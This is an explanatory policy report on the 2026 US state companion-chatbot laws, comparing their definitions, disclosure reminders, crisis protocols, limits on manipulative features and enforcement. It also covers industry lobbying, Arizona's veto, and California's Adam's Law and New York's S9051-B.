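Google also wanted reminders every three hours instead of every hour, to match California and New York. It objected to counting people without an account as users, saying companies could meet the bill's requirements only for people who had logged in. It asked legislators to delete subsection (f), which it said amounted to a private right of action. The state's consumer protection office wanted to strengthen the same subsection, so that any violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice and the office could enforce the law alongside the attorney general.

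Legislators seem to have accepted the change on embedded AI, at least for a time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's comments on SB 3001 (CCIA, 2026) quote the definition from the first House draft. Its opening matches Google's proposed text and omits the phrase about integrated systems. This does not prove that Google caused the change, since others could have asked for it too. Legislators had rewritten the definition again by April, when CCIA was asking them to return to the first House draft.

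Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, went further, telling Transformer that tech lobbyists supply whole bills and then use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support. The Hawaii file supports a milder conclusion, since it shows that Google asked publicly, under its own name, for specific edits to a bill it broadly supported. That is ordinary lobbying, but legislators and parents should still know that Google helped decide the scope of a law that might cover its own chatbot.

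### The advocates' own draft

Critics of the industry also wrote legislation. In January, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay published a model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, drafted by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026). More than 70 organizations endorsed it, including nurses' and farmers' unions and groups founded by bereaved parents, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026).

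The model bill covers every chatbot, so it avoids the argument over companions. Its definition includes any automated system that generates information "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". It has no exemption for customer service, games or embedded features, so it would cover the role-play app, ChatGPT and the shop's bot, and almost certainly the tutor and the AI toy. Gluck and Fryc warn that definitions like this may even include old customer-service programs that follow a fixed script. The drafters chose this breadth because, they argue, chatbots have harmed adults as well as children.

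The duties are also heavier than SB 243's. A provider would have to tell every user that the chatbot is not human, once before its first response, again every hour, and whenever the user asks. It could not use chats to target advertising or use minors' chats to train its models, and it would need adults' consent to train on theirs.

Winters and colleagues want to weaken manipulative companion features by limiting the data those features can use. A provider could use personal data from outside the chat only if it was needed to fulfill a user's request and the user agreed, and it could not build a personality profile beyond what was needed for a request. The limit on outside data does not cover what people type into the chatbot, so a companion could probably still remember earlier conversations.

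The liability section is much stricter. A provider would be liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if it had taken "all reasonable care". "Provider" includes anyone who creates, distributes or makes a chatbot available, so a dentist with an appointment bot could face the same standard as OpenAI. The definition has no limit for small deployers of low-risk bots, though one would seem sensible given how broad it is.

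Both sides therefore offered legislators ready-made wording. EPIC and its partners put their names on the cover and listed their endorsers, but nobody has publicly claimed to have written the text that the six similar bills share.

### The dispute over narrow definitions

Industry groups say broad definitions would burden products that have little to do with the harms that prompted the bills. CCIA names customer-service bots, productivity tools, wellness applications, language apps and AI tutors. NetChoice, another trade group, adds tools for legal self-help, medical triage and accessibility, and says treating them like companion chatbots would be disproportionate. A mistake could cost a small developer a lot, since the GUARD Act's penalties run up to $250,000 per violation. EFF expects some companies to block young users altogether rather than risk a penalty.

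This could hurt some of the children the bills are meant to protect. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that many AI companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups have a similar fear that the bill could keep children from getting homework help or talking to a company's service bot. The argument is much weaker against a law like SB 243, which does not bar children from using chatbots.

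The groups also complain that the definitions are vague, but they are less consistent about this. In its comments on another Hawaii bill, HB 1782, CCIA (2026) criticized a definition covering AI that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation" as "open-ended" and "subjective". Yet CCIA called the first House draft of SB 3001 "more precise", though it uses almost the same words. CCIA may have preferred that draft for its exclusions. But NetChoice finds exclusions unclear too, and says that an exemption for services on "a narrow and discrete topic" gives companies no workable standard. More exemptions may therefore give companies more freedom but not much more certainty.

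Small businesses have a different objection. Aidgentic, a firm that builds AI tools for other companies in Hawaii, opposed SB 3001 because it would make local operators responsible for flaws in models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had trained. It said an operator cannot guarantee that another company's model will never produce harmful text. This is true, but the bill's limits on sexual material required only "reasonable measures". An operator can usually add a filter or a hotline notice, or choose a different model. Aidgentic has a better case for also putting duties on the companies that train the models.

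Critics of narrow definitions reply that people also become attached to products outside the companion category. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 survey in which many users treated general-purpose assistants as companions, and concludes that this raises issues similar to those raised by companion apps. An exemption for embedded chatbots could also make a child's protection depend on where the conversation takes place. If a company offers the same model in its own app and inside a messaging service, a suicidal message might produce a hotline number only in the app.

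Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which pushed for an alternative to Hawaii's bill, told Transformer that weak laws would end up "cementing the status quo", because legislators would feel they had fixed the problem. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, was concerned about leaving enforcement to attorneys general, who may lack the staff. Hawaii's consumer protection office was also worried about its resources, and in its testimony on SB 3001 it asked for money to hire a technologist who could explain to its lawyers how AI systems work.

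A law can use different definitions for different duties. A broad definition suits a hotline referral, which is a small burden and does no harm in a homework app. A ban on use by minors needs a narrower one because it does far more harm when it covers the wrong product. The May text of the GUARD Act partly works this way, with disclosures for chatbots in general and age checks only for AI companions. New York legislators took another approach in a bill on minors, S9051-B. As Fox Rothschild describes it, the bill covers companions that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" and prohibits unprompted emotional questions to users under 18. Removing those questions for minors is therefore part of complying with S9051-B, whereas a company that removes them may escape regulation under New York's earlier law altogether.

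## What became of the bills?

Ten states enacted companion chatbot laws between March and July 2026, joining California and New York, which had passed theirs in 2025. By early December, only Hawaii's new law was in force. The other nine take effect in 2027, starting with Oregon's and Washington's on January 1.

Most of the bills did not become law. By November, Gluck and Fryc had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, so the ten laws are roughly 8% of the bills filed. Some of the stricter bills passed one chamber and then failed, including a Maryland bill that would have required hourly reminders to every user that the chatbot was not human, and an Oklahoma bill that would have required similar reminders to minors every 30 minutes. Michigan's SB 760 had passed one chamber and was still pending in November.

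Republican and Democratic states both passed laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to the Trump administration, which discouraged other state AI laws but asked Congress to leave child safety laws alone.

### How many states passed laws in 2026?

In late June, MultiState reported that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026, but it named only eleven. Two of those, California and New York, had older laws, so nine states were new. Hawaii became the tenth when its governor signed a law on July 14. The ten new laws and the two older ones add up to the twelve that Tobey and colleagues counted in September.

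The Virginia commission's figure of 16 signed chatbot bills by the end of July may also include laws from 2025. An August version of the tracker by Gluck and Fryc lists 16 signed measures, but five of them are the 2025 laws. If the commission counted the same 16, governors had signed only 11 chatbot bills in 2026: the 10 companion laws and a measure in New York's budget, S 9008C.

Sources give two numbers for Nebraska's law. AI Law Wiki's *News April 14 2026* (2026) calls it LB 1185, the bill Google supported, while Orrick calls it LB 525. Both sources describe a Conversational AI Safety Act signed in mid-April, so legislators probably moved the text from one bill into the other.

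The table's rows for Hawaii, Oregon and Washington are based on the final texts, and the other rows are based on the trackers and law firms. "March text" marks an enforcement rule from before the bill's final passage, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Only Oregon's penalty amount is confirmed. Hawaii and Washington rely on their general consumer protection laws.

| State and bill | Takes effect | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors | Crisis protocol | Age assurance | Who may sue, and penalties |
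|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 1263 | 2027 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Referral, then escalation | Must estimate age | – |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 2027 | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Referral; also covers harm to others | No duty | – |
| Georgia SB 540 | 2027 | Every 3 hours | Every hour (MultiState: every 3 hours) | Referral, then escalation; also covers eating disorders | Must estimate age where the risk of explicit content justifies it | Attorney general (March text) |
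| Hawaii SB 3001 | July 14, 2026 | Notice if users could be misled | Every hour, or a permanent notice | Referral | No duty | State only |
| Idaho SB 1297 | July 1, 2027 | Notice, no interval | Every 3 hours | Referral | No duty | Attorney general (March text) |
| Iowa SF 2417 | 2027 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Referral | No duty | Attorney general (March text) |
| Nebraska LB 525 | July 1, 2027 | Notice, no interval | Every 3 hours | Referral | No duty | Attorney general only |
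| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Notice if users could be misled | Every 3 hours | Referral, then further intervention | No duty | Injured people: actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Rhode Island SB 2195 | 2027 | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Referral; also covers harm to others | No duty | – |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | At the start and every 3 hours | At the start and every hour | Referral; also covers eating disorders | No duty | State and injured people |

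Connecticut's law differs most from the rest. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on June 2, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026). According to Tobey and colleagues, it bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The law resembles the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025 because he feared it could lead to a ban on minors' use of such chatbots. Rhode Island, by contrast, added no special duties for minors.

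### Hawaii's signature and Arizona's veto

Of the six similar bills that Transformer compared in March, five became law in some form. Hawaii's changed a lot before it passed. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) includes some of what Google had asked for in February. Only people with an account or profile count as users, and nobody can bring a private suit under the law. But operators must give known minors reminders every hour, rather than every three hours as Google wanted, unless they keep a notice permanently on the screen. Legislators also sided with the state's consumer protection office and made every violation an unfair or deceptive practice.

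Legislators settled the fight over embedded chatbots with something of a compromise, adopting New York's three-part definition without an exemption for embedded products. The law doesn't cover the summary tool in Google Docs because the tool never asks unprompted emotional questions. It does cover a companion inside a social media app if the companion meets the definition.

Small businesses got less of what they wanted. The developer of a model is not liable when another company uses the model to build a companion, a provision Aidgentic had objected to.

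Arizona's HB 2311 passed the Senate 28 to 0 and the House 35 to 20 in June, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it on June 19. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, Hobbs objected that the bill prohibited families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to bring cases.

The bill's provisions support these objections. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, which were $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. An operator that broke the rules for 10,000 children would have paid no more than $50 per child. The attorney general could not adopt a rule or reach a settlement that went beyond the bill's express requirements. The bill also could not "support" a private suit under any other law, so companies might have argued that families could not use a violation as evidence in an ordinary injury case.

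The veto left Arizona without the bill's crisis protocol and protections for minors. Hawaii's governor signed a law that also blocks private suits, in nearly the same words, but it lacks the Arizona bill's cap and its restrictions on the attorney general.

### Oregon: does the chatbot have to interrupt?

Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, an article for companies that use chatbots, reported in March that operators would have to interrupt a conversation to deliver a crisis referral. The firm called this requirement unique to Oregon, but the final law does not contain it.

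The first version of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) required an operator's protocol to "immediately interrupt" a conversation in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The Senate removed that duty on February 16. The amended text instead required the chatbot to keep giving the hotline's details for as long as the user kept expressing such thoughts. A House committee rewrote the protocol again ten days later and approved the bill 8 to 0, according to Nieubuurt's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (2026).

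The Oregon Legislative Assembly's final text requires the chatbot to give the user a referral, contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis line. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer support line instead. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the protocol must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices. An operator could choose to stop the chat as that intervention, but the law does not require it.

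Baker Botts cites the final text but describes two other duties that also match the first version, hourly reminders for minors and annual reports to the Oregon Health Authority. The final law requires reminders every three hours, and operators post their reports on a public website. At the end of April, Orrick still listed "crisis referral interruptions" among Oregon's requirements.

A company that relied on the article's mistake might build a product that cuts off people in a crisis, although legislators had chosen to leave the next step to clinical judgment. Companies still need software that recognizes suicidal messages, because the referral depends on it. AB 1988, a California bill with a "crisis interruption pause", also failed.

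Oregon goes further than California's SB 243 in other ways. Its duties toward minors apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so an operator cannot rely as easily on a false birth year. The operator must then take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence, or from making the minor feel guilty for ending a chat.

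Baker Botts compares the right to sue under Oregon's law to the one under Illinois' biometric privacy law, which led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. The comparison is partly fair, because Oregon's law, like SB 243, doesn't define "violation." But the Illinois law lets people sue without actual harm, while Oregon plaintiffs must show a loss of money or property or some other injury in fact, which should keep many technical violations out of court.

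### Washington's limits on manipulation

Washington Governor Bob Ferguson requested HB 2225, and the legislature passed it in March, 43 to 5 in the Senate and 74 to 21 in the House. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires the operator to tell every user that the chatbot is not human, at the start and then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors.

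A 15-year-old who chats for three and a half hours would see four notices in Washington, one at the start and three during the chat. In Oregon, the same teenager would see an initial disclosure and one reminder, which is required every three hours. Reminders in both states must repeat that the chatbot is artificial, but only Oregon's must also suggest a break. Washington's law does not define "continuous interaction", so it is unclear whether a pause for dinner resets the time until the next notice.

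The larger change is a set of use restrictions, rules that forbid certain chatbot behavior instead of requiring a notice. Operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one. The law gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
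- imitating a romantic partnership;
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- encouraging the minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to come back often;
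- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Some of these are easy to recognize. A chatbot that asks a child to buy a virtual ring "or I'll be lonely" would break the rule on purchases, and probably the one on romance. Praise is harder to judge, because when a tutor-like companion tells a student "You're brilliant" after every answer, the praise may be meant to encourage the student, to keep them online, or both. The text covers only praise "designed" for attachment or longer use, so a case might depend on what the company's internal tests measured.

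The restrictions apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". The second condition covers a cartoon companion sold to children even if its operator never asks users their age. A teenager who lies about their age on an app for adults gets only the general protections, which include a requirement that operators take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human when asked.

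A violation of Washington's companion chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that this gives people a private right of action. However, the consumer protection act only lets people sue over injuries to their "business or property", so a parent whose child spent $300 on gifts for a chatbot has a clearer claim than one whose child became withdrawn.

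### Tennessee's felony bill becomes a study

Tennessee's SB 1493, the harshest proposal of the year, ended as a research assignment. Senator Becky Massey filed the bill in December 2025. According to the summary in LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), the original text would have made it a felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, provide emotional support "through open-ended conversations", act as a companion, or pose as a licensed mental health professional.

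National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill would criminalize mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. This seems right, given the bill's wording. An engineer who trained a general-purpose assistant to respond kindly to a grieving user could have faced the same charge as somebody who trained a chatbot to encourage suicide. The requirement that the training be done "knowingly" would not have protected the engineer much, since companies train their assistants to be supportive on purpose.

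The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill with amendments in March. Both chambers amended and passed it on April 23, the House by 88 to 0, and the governor signed it on May 22, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026). The law orders the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a state research body, to study AI and report by January 31, 2027, but it creates no crime.

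In its research plan, TACIR (2026) says it will examine how large the risks are, how they arise from the models and the way people use them, and which remedies are likely to be effective and feasible. Another chatbot bill, SB 1700, also became a study, which will start after the first. According to a separate TACIR plan, a third bill, SB 2171, would have required developers to write safety plans and report safety incidents to the attorney general. It did not pass.

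LegiList shows Tennessee's SB 1493 as "enacted" above a summary of the original version, which made training companion chatbots a felony. A reader who saw only that page could wrongly conclude that the felony became law.

### Mental health chatbots

Companion laws require operators to handle a crisis safely. A separate group of laws covers chatbots that act as therapists. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with such laws: Illinois, Nevada and Utah from 2025, followed by Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

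MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah as prohibiting AI from providing therapy independently while allowing limited uses with disclosures and privacy protections. Utah is less strict than the other two, since it lets mental health chatbots operate if they meet its conditions.

Tennessee's SB 1580, which took effect on July 1, bans posing as a mental health professional. It concerns only what a chatbot claims to be. A chatbot that told a user "I'm a licensed psychologist" would break the rule, but one that discussed the user's panic attacks for an hour without claiming a license might not. In Illinois, the same conversation could count as therapy.

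Tennessee's approach is easier to enforce, because a false claim to a license is visible in the chat log, while the line between therapy and a supportive conversation can't be seen there. It also leaves people free to use a chatbot for comfort. But it does little to protect a user who knows that the chatbot has no license and follows its bad advice anyway.

Several companion chatbot laws now contain similar rules. Hawaii's law bars operators from programming a companion to say that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. Colorado's also covers other licensed work, including that of dietitians and attorneys. Connecticut's goes beyond claims. With narrow exceptions, it bars companies from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services".

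### A patchwork, or a common model?

Industry groups complain that companies now face rules that vary from state to state. CCIA, a trade group, argues that differing definitions, duties and enforcement raise costs and create legal uncertainty, and it wants a consistent national approach (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

Some lawyers and analysts who don't represent the industry's position also see real differences among the laws. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that complying with California's law is enough in Washington and Oregon. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that the three states' laws "diverge in meaningful ways" in scope, requirements and enforcement.

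Others think the states are converging. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, call the laws "more alike than they are different", because all of them impose a few duties toward everyone and most add protections for minors. MultiState suggests that states may be reaching a consensus without Congress. Whether the laws look alike depends a lot on which ones are compared. IAPP's *A view from DC*, for example, called Idaho's bill "unique" while describing a "rapidly emerging patchwork", but Orrick says that the law closely follows Nebraska's.

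Part of the similarity comes from shared drafting. Many sponsors started from SB 243, and half of the ten new laws grew out of the similar bills that Transformer compared. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Similar laws are easier to comply with, but similarity that comes from shared drafting is weak evidence that legislators in different states independently reached the same conclusions.

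The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is not very strong for reminders. A company could notify every user at the start of a chat and every three hours, and give minors an hourly notice that also suggests a break. That should satisfy the reminder rules in all twelve states, and no state forbids extra notices. A single crisis protocol could likewise satisfy the states' crisis rules if it met Oregon's clinical standard and covered eating disorders and threats to others.

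Differences in which chatbots the laws cover are a bigger problem. Oregon's law applies only if a chatbot asks unprompted emotional questions, but Washington's has no such condition, so the same product can count as a companion chatbot in Washington but not in Oregon. Even specialists disagree about how to classify the laws. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut among the states that cover any chatbot simulating human conversation, while Eichen and Leong leave it out of that group. A company can follow the strictest rules everywhere, but then its customer-service bot may need safeguards meant for simulated romantic partners.

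Rules on age are also hard to standardize. Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, while Hawaii's legislature said it wanted to avoid mandatory collection of identity documents. An operator can satisfy both by estimating age without documents. Arizona's vetoed bill would have barred operators from making access depend on facial age estimation unless federal law required it, so a company that used face scans in Colorado would have needed another method in Arizona.

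Differences in enforcement do not require different products, but they change the consequences of a mistake. If a missed reminder injures a teenager, the family can sue for at least $1,000 in Oregon, while only the attorney general can act in Nebraska. Large companies can plan for these differences, but a small developer may need to pay a lawyer to read twelve definitions before it knows whether any of the rules apply.

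## What do the stricter California and New York laws add?

California and New York already had companion chatbot laws, and in September and October 2026 each added a stricter law for users under 18. California's SB 1119 requires companies to assess how their chatbots could harm children and reduce the risks they find. New York's S9051-B prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot features. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of California's new duties start on July 1, 2027.

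SB 1119 is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. Another of Newsom's new laws puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

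### What Adam's Law requires

An operator must determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. In an app, it can mostly rely on the age signal from the phone's operating system. Eichen and Leong explain that in a web browser, where there may be no signal, operators must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft rules for that law allow face scans, identity documents and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor. A user's own statement of their age is not enough.

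Few operators of general-purpose assistants are likely to treat every user as a child, because that would limit adults to two hours a day. An operator can also exclude children entirely, and then it only has to check ages and publish how it checks them.

Operators that admit children must carry out a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, lists four "covered harms" to look for:

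- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The assessment must summarize the company's test results and methods. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no tests of its own. Companies must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they found.

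Some descriptions of the law are out of date because legislators kept changing the bill. GovBuddy's summary says that the assessment is annual, but the final text requires one only before a release. A chatbot already on the market on July 1, 2027 needs no assessment until its operator substantially changes it, although most companies update their models too often for this to matter for long. Shortly before the final vote, legislators also removed a general duty to keep a chatbot from posing an unreasonable risk to minors. That duty still appears in earlier digests of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces.

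By default, a child can chat for at most one hour per session and two hours per day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications are off. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, except for some uses such as keeping the child safe. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator can apparently leave memory on if it has effective guardrails. Only a parent can change the defaults, so a teenager whose parents never link an account keeps them until 18.

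The rule on parental alerts is weaker than Lecher's description, in which an operator will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the law, an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator must tell a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It must then also keep the relevant chats for at least three years.

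There are good reasons to let operators choose whether to alert a parent. Some children are in danger from their parents, and a child who expects an alert may stop confiding in anyone. But an operator could choose the crisis line every time, and a parent might then learn nothing until after an injury.

Adam's Law also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of output, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romance, claiming to have emotions, encouraging reliance for emotional support and giving praise "disproportionate to the context". Operators may not use what a child confides in a chat to target advertising, but they may show a labelled advertisement based on a product the child expressed interest in. For example, a 14-year-old who asks about running shoes can be shown an advertisement for shoes.

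Independent audits start later and cover fewer companies. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and another is due every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most makers of small companion apps. The public and the attorney general each get only a summary, but the attorney general can request the full report "for cause".

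### Who can sue in California?

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents can sue too, but only over actual harm caused by a violation of certain duties, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on output. They cannot sue over a missing risk assessment or audit. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".

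For small injuries, this is less generous than SB 243. Under SB 243, the 15-year-old in the earlier example, who missed 20 break reminders and could prove a loss of $400, could claim $1,000 or $20,000, depending on how a court counts violations. Adam's Law repeals the reminder requirement that the claim was based on and sets no minimum award. If the $400 were the only harm, the user would get nothing from a private suit. A child with a serious injury could still recover the full loss.

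The repeal also leaves a gap, because it takes effect six months before most of the replacement duties. Read literally, the law lets operators drop the break reminders and the measures against sexually explicit images for the first half of 2027. SB 243's crisis protocol and other laws still apply to everyone in those months, and few companies would remove a working safeguard for only six months. Still, a family whose child was harmed by a missing reminder in March 2027 could not sue over it under either chatbot law.

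### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York's law is broad enough to cover ChatGPT and Gemini. It exempts customer-service bots and research or technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) calls the following features unsafe for minors:

1. suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, real or fictional, or that it feels human emotions;
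2. stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. presenting output as its personal opinion or an emotional appeal, even if the user asks for one;
4. flattery or sycophancy;
5. unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response;
6. using information about the user's health or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago;
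7. deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature;
8. any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it in a regulation;
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encouraging the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help;
11. putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
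12. producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Many of these are easy to defend, but some also restrict useful features. A history lesson in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln seems to violate the first item. The sixth has no exception for safety, so a chatbot could not use a child's mention of suicide yesterday to respond more carefully today. California's limit on memory has such an exception.

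The age rule makes the law broader than its title suggests. An operator may provide the twelve features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so an adult who has not gone through an age check has to get the child's version. This applies even though the law defines a minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which resembles the weak knowledge standard in SB 243.

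The approved methods for checking age come from New York's rules on addictive social media feeds. Until those rules or new ones are in effect, an operator must use a method that reasonably guards against circumvention. It can accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one has to work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* mentions only the option without government identification. The operator must delete the information right after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

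Only the attorney general can sue under the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order the company to pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the state could also seek to shut a chatbot down.

Like SB 243, the New York law does not define "violation". Suppose one bad update makes a chatbot flatter 10,000 children. If the update counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $25,000. If each child counts separately, it is $250 million. The stricter California law is clearer because it sets the penalty per affected child. If the same update broke one of that law's rules through negligence, the maximum would be $50 million.

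### One reply under both laws

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about a terrible day at school, with a failed test and then a fight with a friend. The chatbot replies, "That sounds really hard, but you got through it. I'm proud of you."

The last sentence probably violates New York's law. Pride is a human emotion, and the reply suggests that the chatbot feels it. The reply may also imply a relationship, since people mostly say this to those they are close to, and parents and coaches say it with some authority. The operator could argue that "I'm proud of you" is a figure of speech that no teenager would take literally, but the law prohibits output "suggesting" emotion, whether or not the child believes it. The law also doesn't excuse a company that took reasonable care to prevent such replies.

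Flattery is a weaker charge, because the praise is mild and the teenager did get through the day. The ban on unprompted emotional content probably doesn't apply, since the chatbot was responding to what the teenager had just said.

In California, the sentence alone would rarely decide the case. It arguably counts as a claim that the chatbot is capable of emotion, which is on California's list too, but the legal question is whether the operator took reasonable measures to prevent such claims. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid them, tested it on thousands of conversations and fixed most of the failures could probably defend one slip, while a company that had never tested for them would have a much weaker defense. One kind sentence after a bad day is not excessive praise, and a family would find it very hard to show that it caused serious emotional distress.

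The answer could change if the chatbot said the same thing every night and added that it understood the teenager better than anyone at school did. In California, these messages could be evidence that the operator had failed to control two things on the list, emotional reliance and claims of a special relationship. In New York, they would add violations to a case the state could already bring.

The next day, the chatbot might open with, "Are you feeling better about your friend?" New York prohibits this because the question is unprompted and uses personal information from an earlier session. In California, the chatbot would not remember the fight unless a parent had turned memory on.

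LaCasse reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum drew a similar contrast, calling California's approach a governance framework and New York's a set of broad "categorical" prohibitions. The difference is partly one of degree, because California also lists forbidden outputs. New York's rule is easier to check, since an investigator can read the prohibited sentence in a chat log without knowing how the company tested its chatbot. It also covers replies that are probably harmless or even kind. California's rule takes more account of context, but it relies on companies to assess themselves honestly, and no outside audit is due before 2029.

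### How OpenAI came to support a California law

Adam's Law began with Newsom's veto of AB 1064, the stricter bill on minors, in October 2025. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said it would have kept children from being "the subject of companion chatbots and AI therapists", according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also cited a report that tech companies had lobbied heavily. Newsom promised to help develop another bill in 2026 that would let young people use AI safely.

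Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined with OpenAI on a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Voters would have decided on it directly, without the usual hearings and amendments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of SB 1119, a coalition of child safety and civil society groups criticized both the measure and the process. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then dropped the measure.

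The measure's framework continued in two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Senator Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Common Sense Media welcomed both in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). The Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66 to 8 in May, but the Senate set it aside on August 30 at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). By then, the three legislators were working together on SB 1119, which passed the Assembly on August 31.

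OpenAI's support came late, in an August 28 letter telling Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119 (OpenAI, 2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that legislators adopted their last amendments the same day. The bill's digests indicate that these amendments removed the right to seek punitive damages and the unreasonable-risk duty, which had been in the bill for only eleven days. They also stopped auditors' full reports from going automatically to the attorney general. The timing does not show that OpenAI asked for any of these changes, and Wicks said that the bill's authors had negotiated with stakeholders for months.

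Supporting the bill also required fairly little of OpenAI. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, describes a new teen version of ChatGPT that already had age prediction, parental controls and a ban on romantic engagement. A law would make competitors build similar safeguards. But some disagreements remain. OpenAI calls memory "integral" to its teen product, while the law turns it off by default for users under 16. OpenAI's list of provisions it supports also omits the one-hour and two-hour limits, and according to the letter, further study could "improve key provisions".

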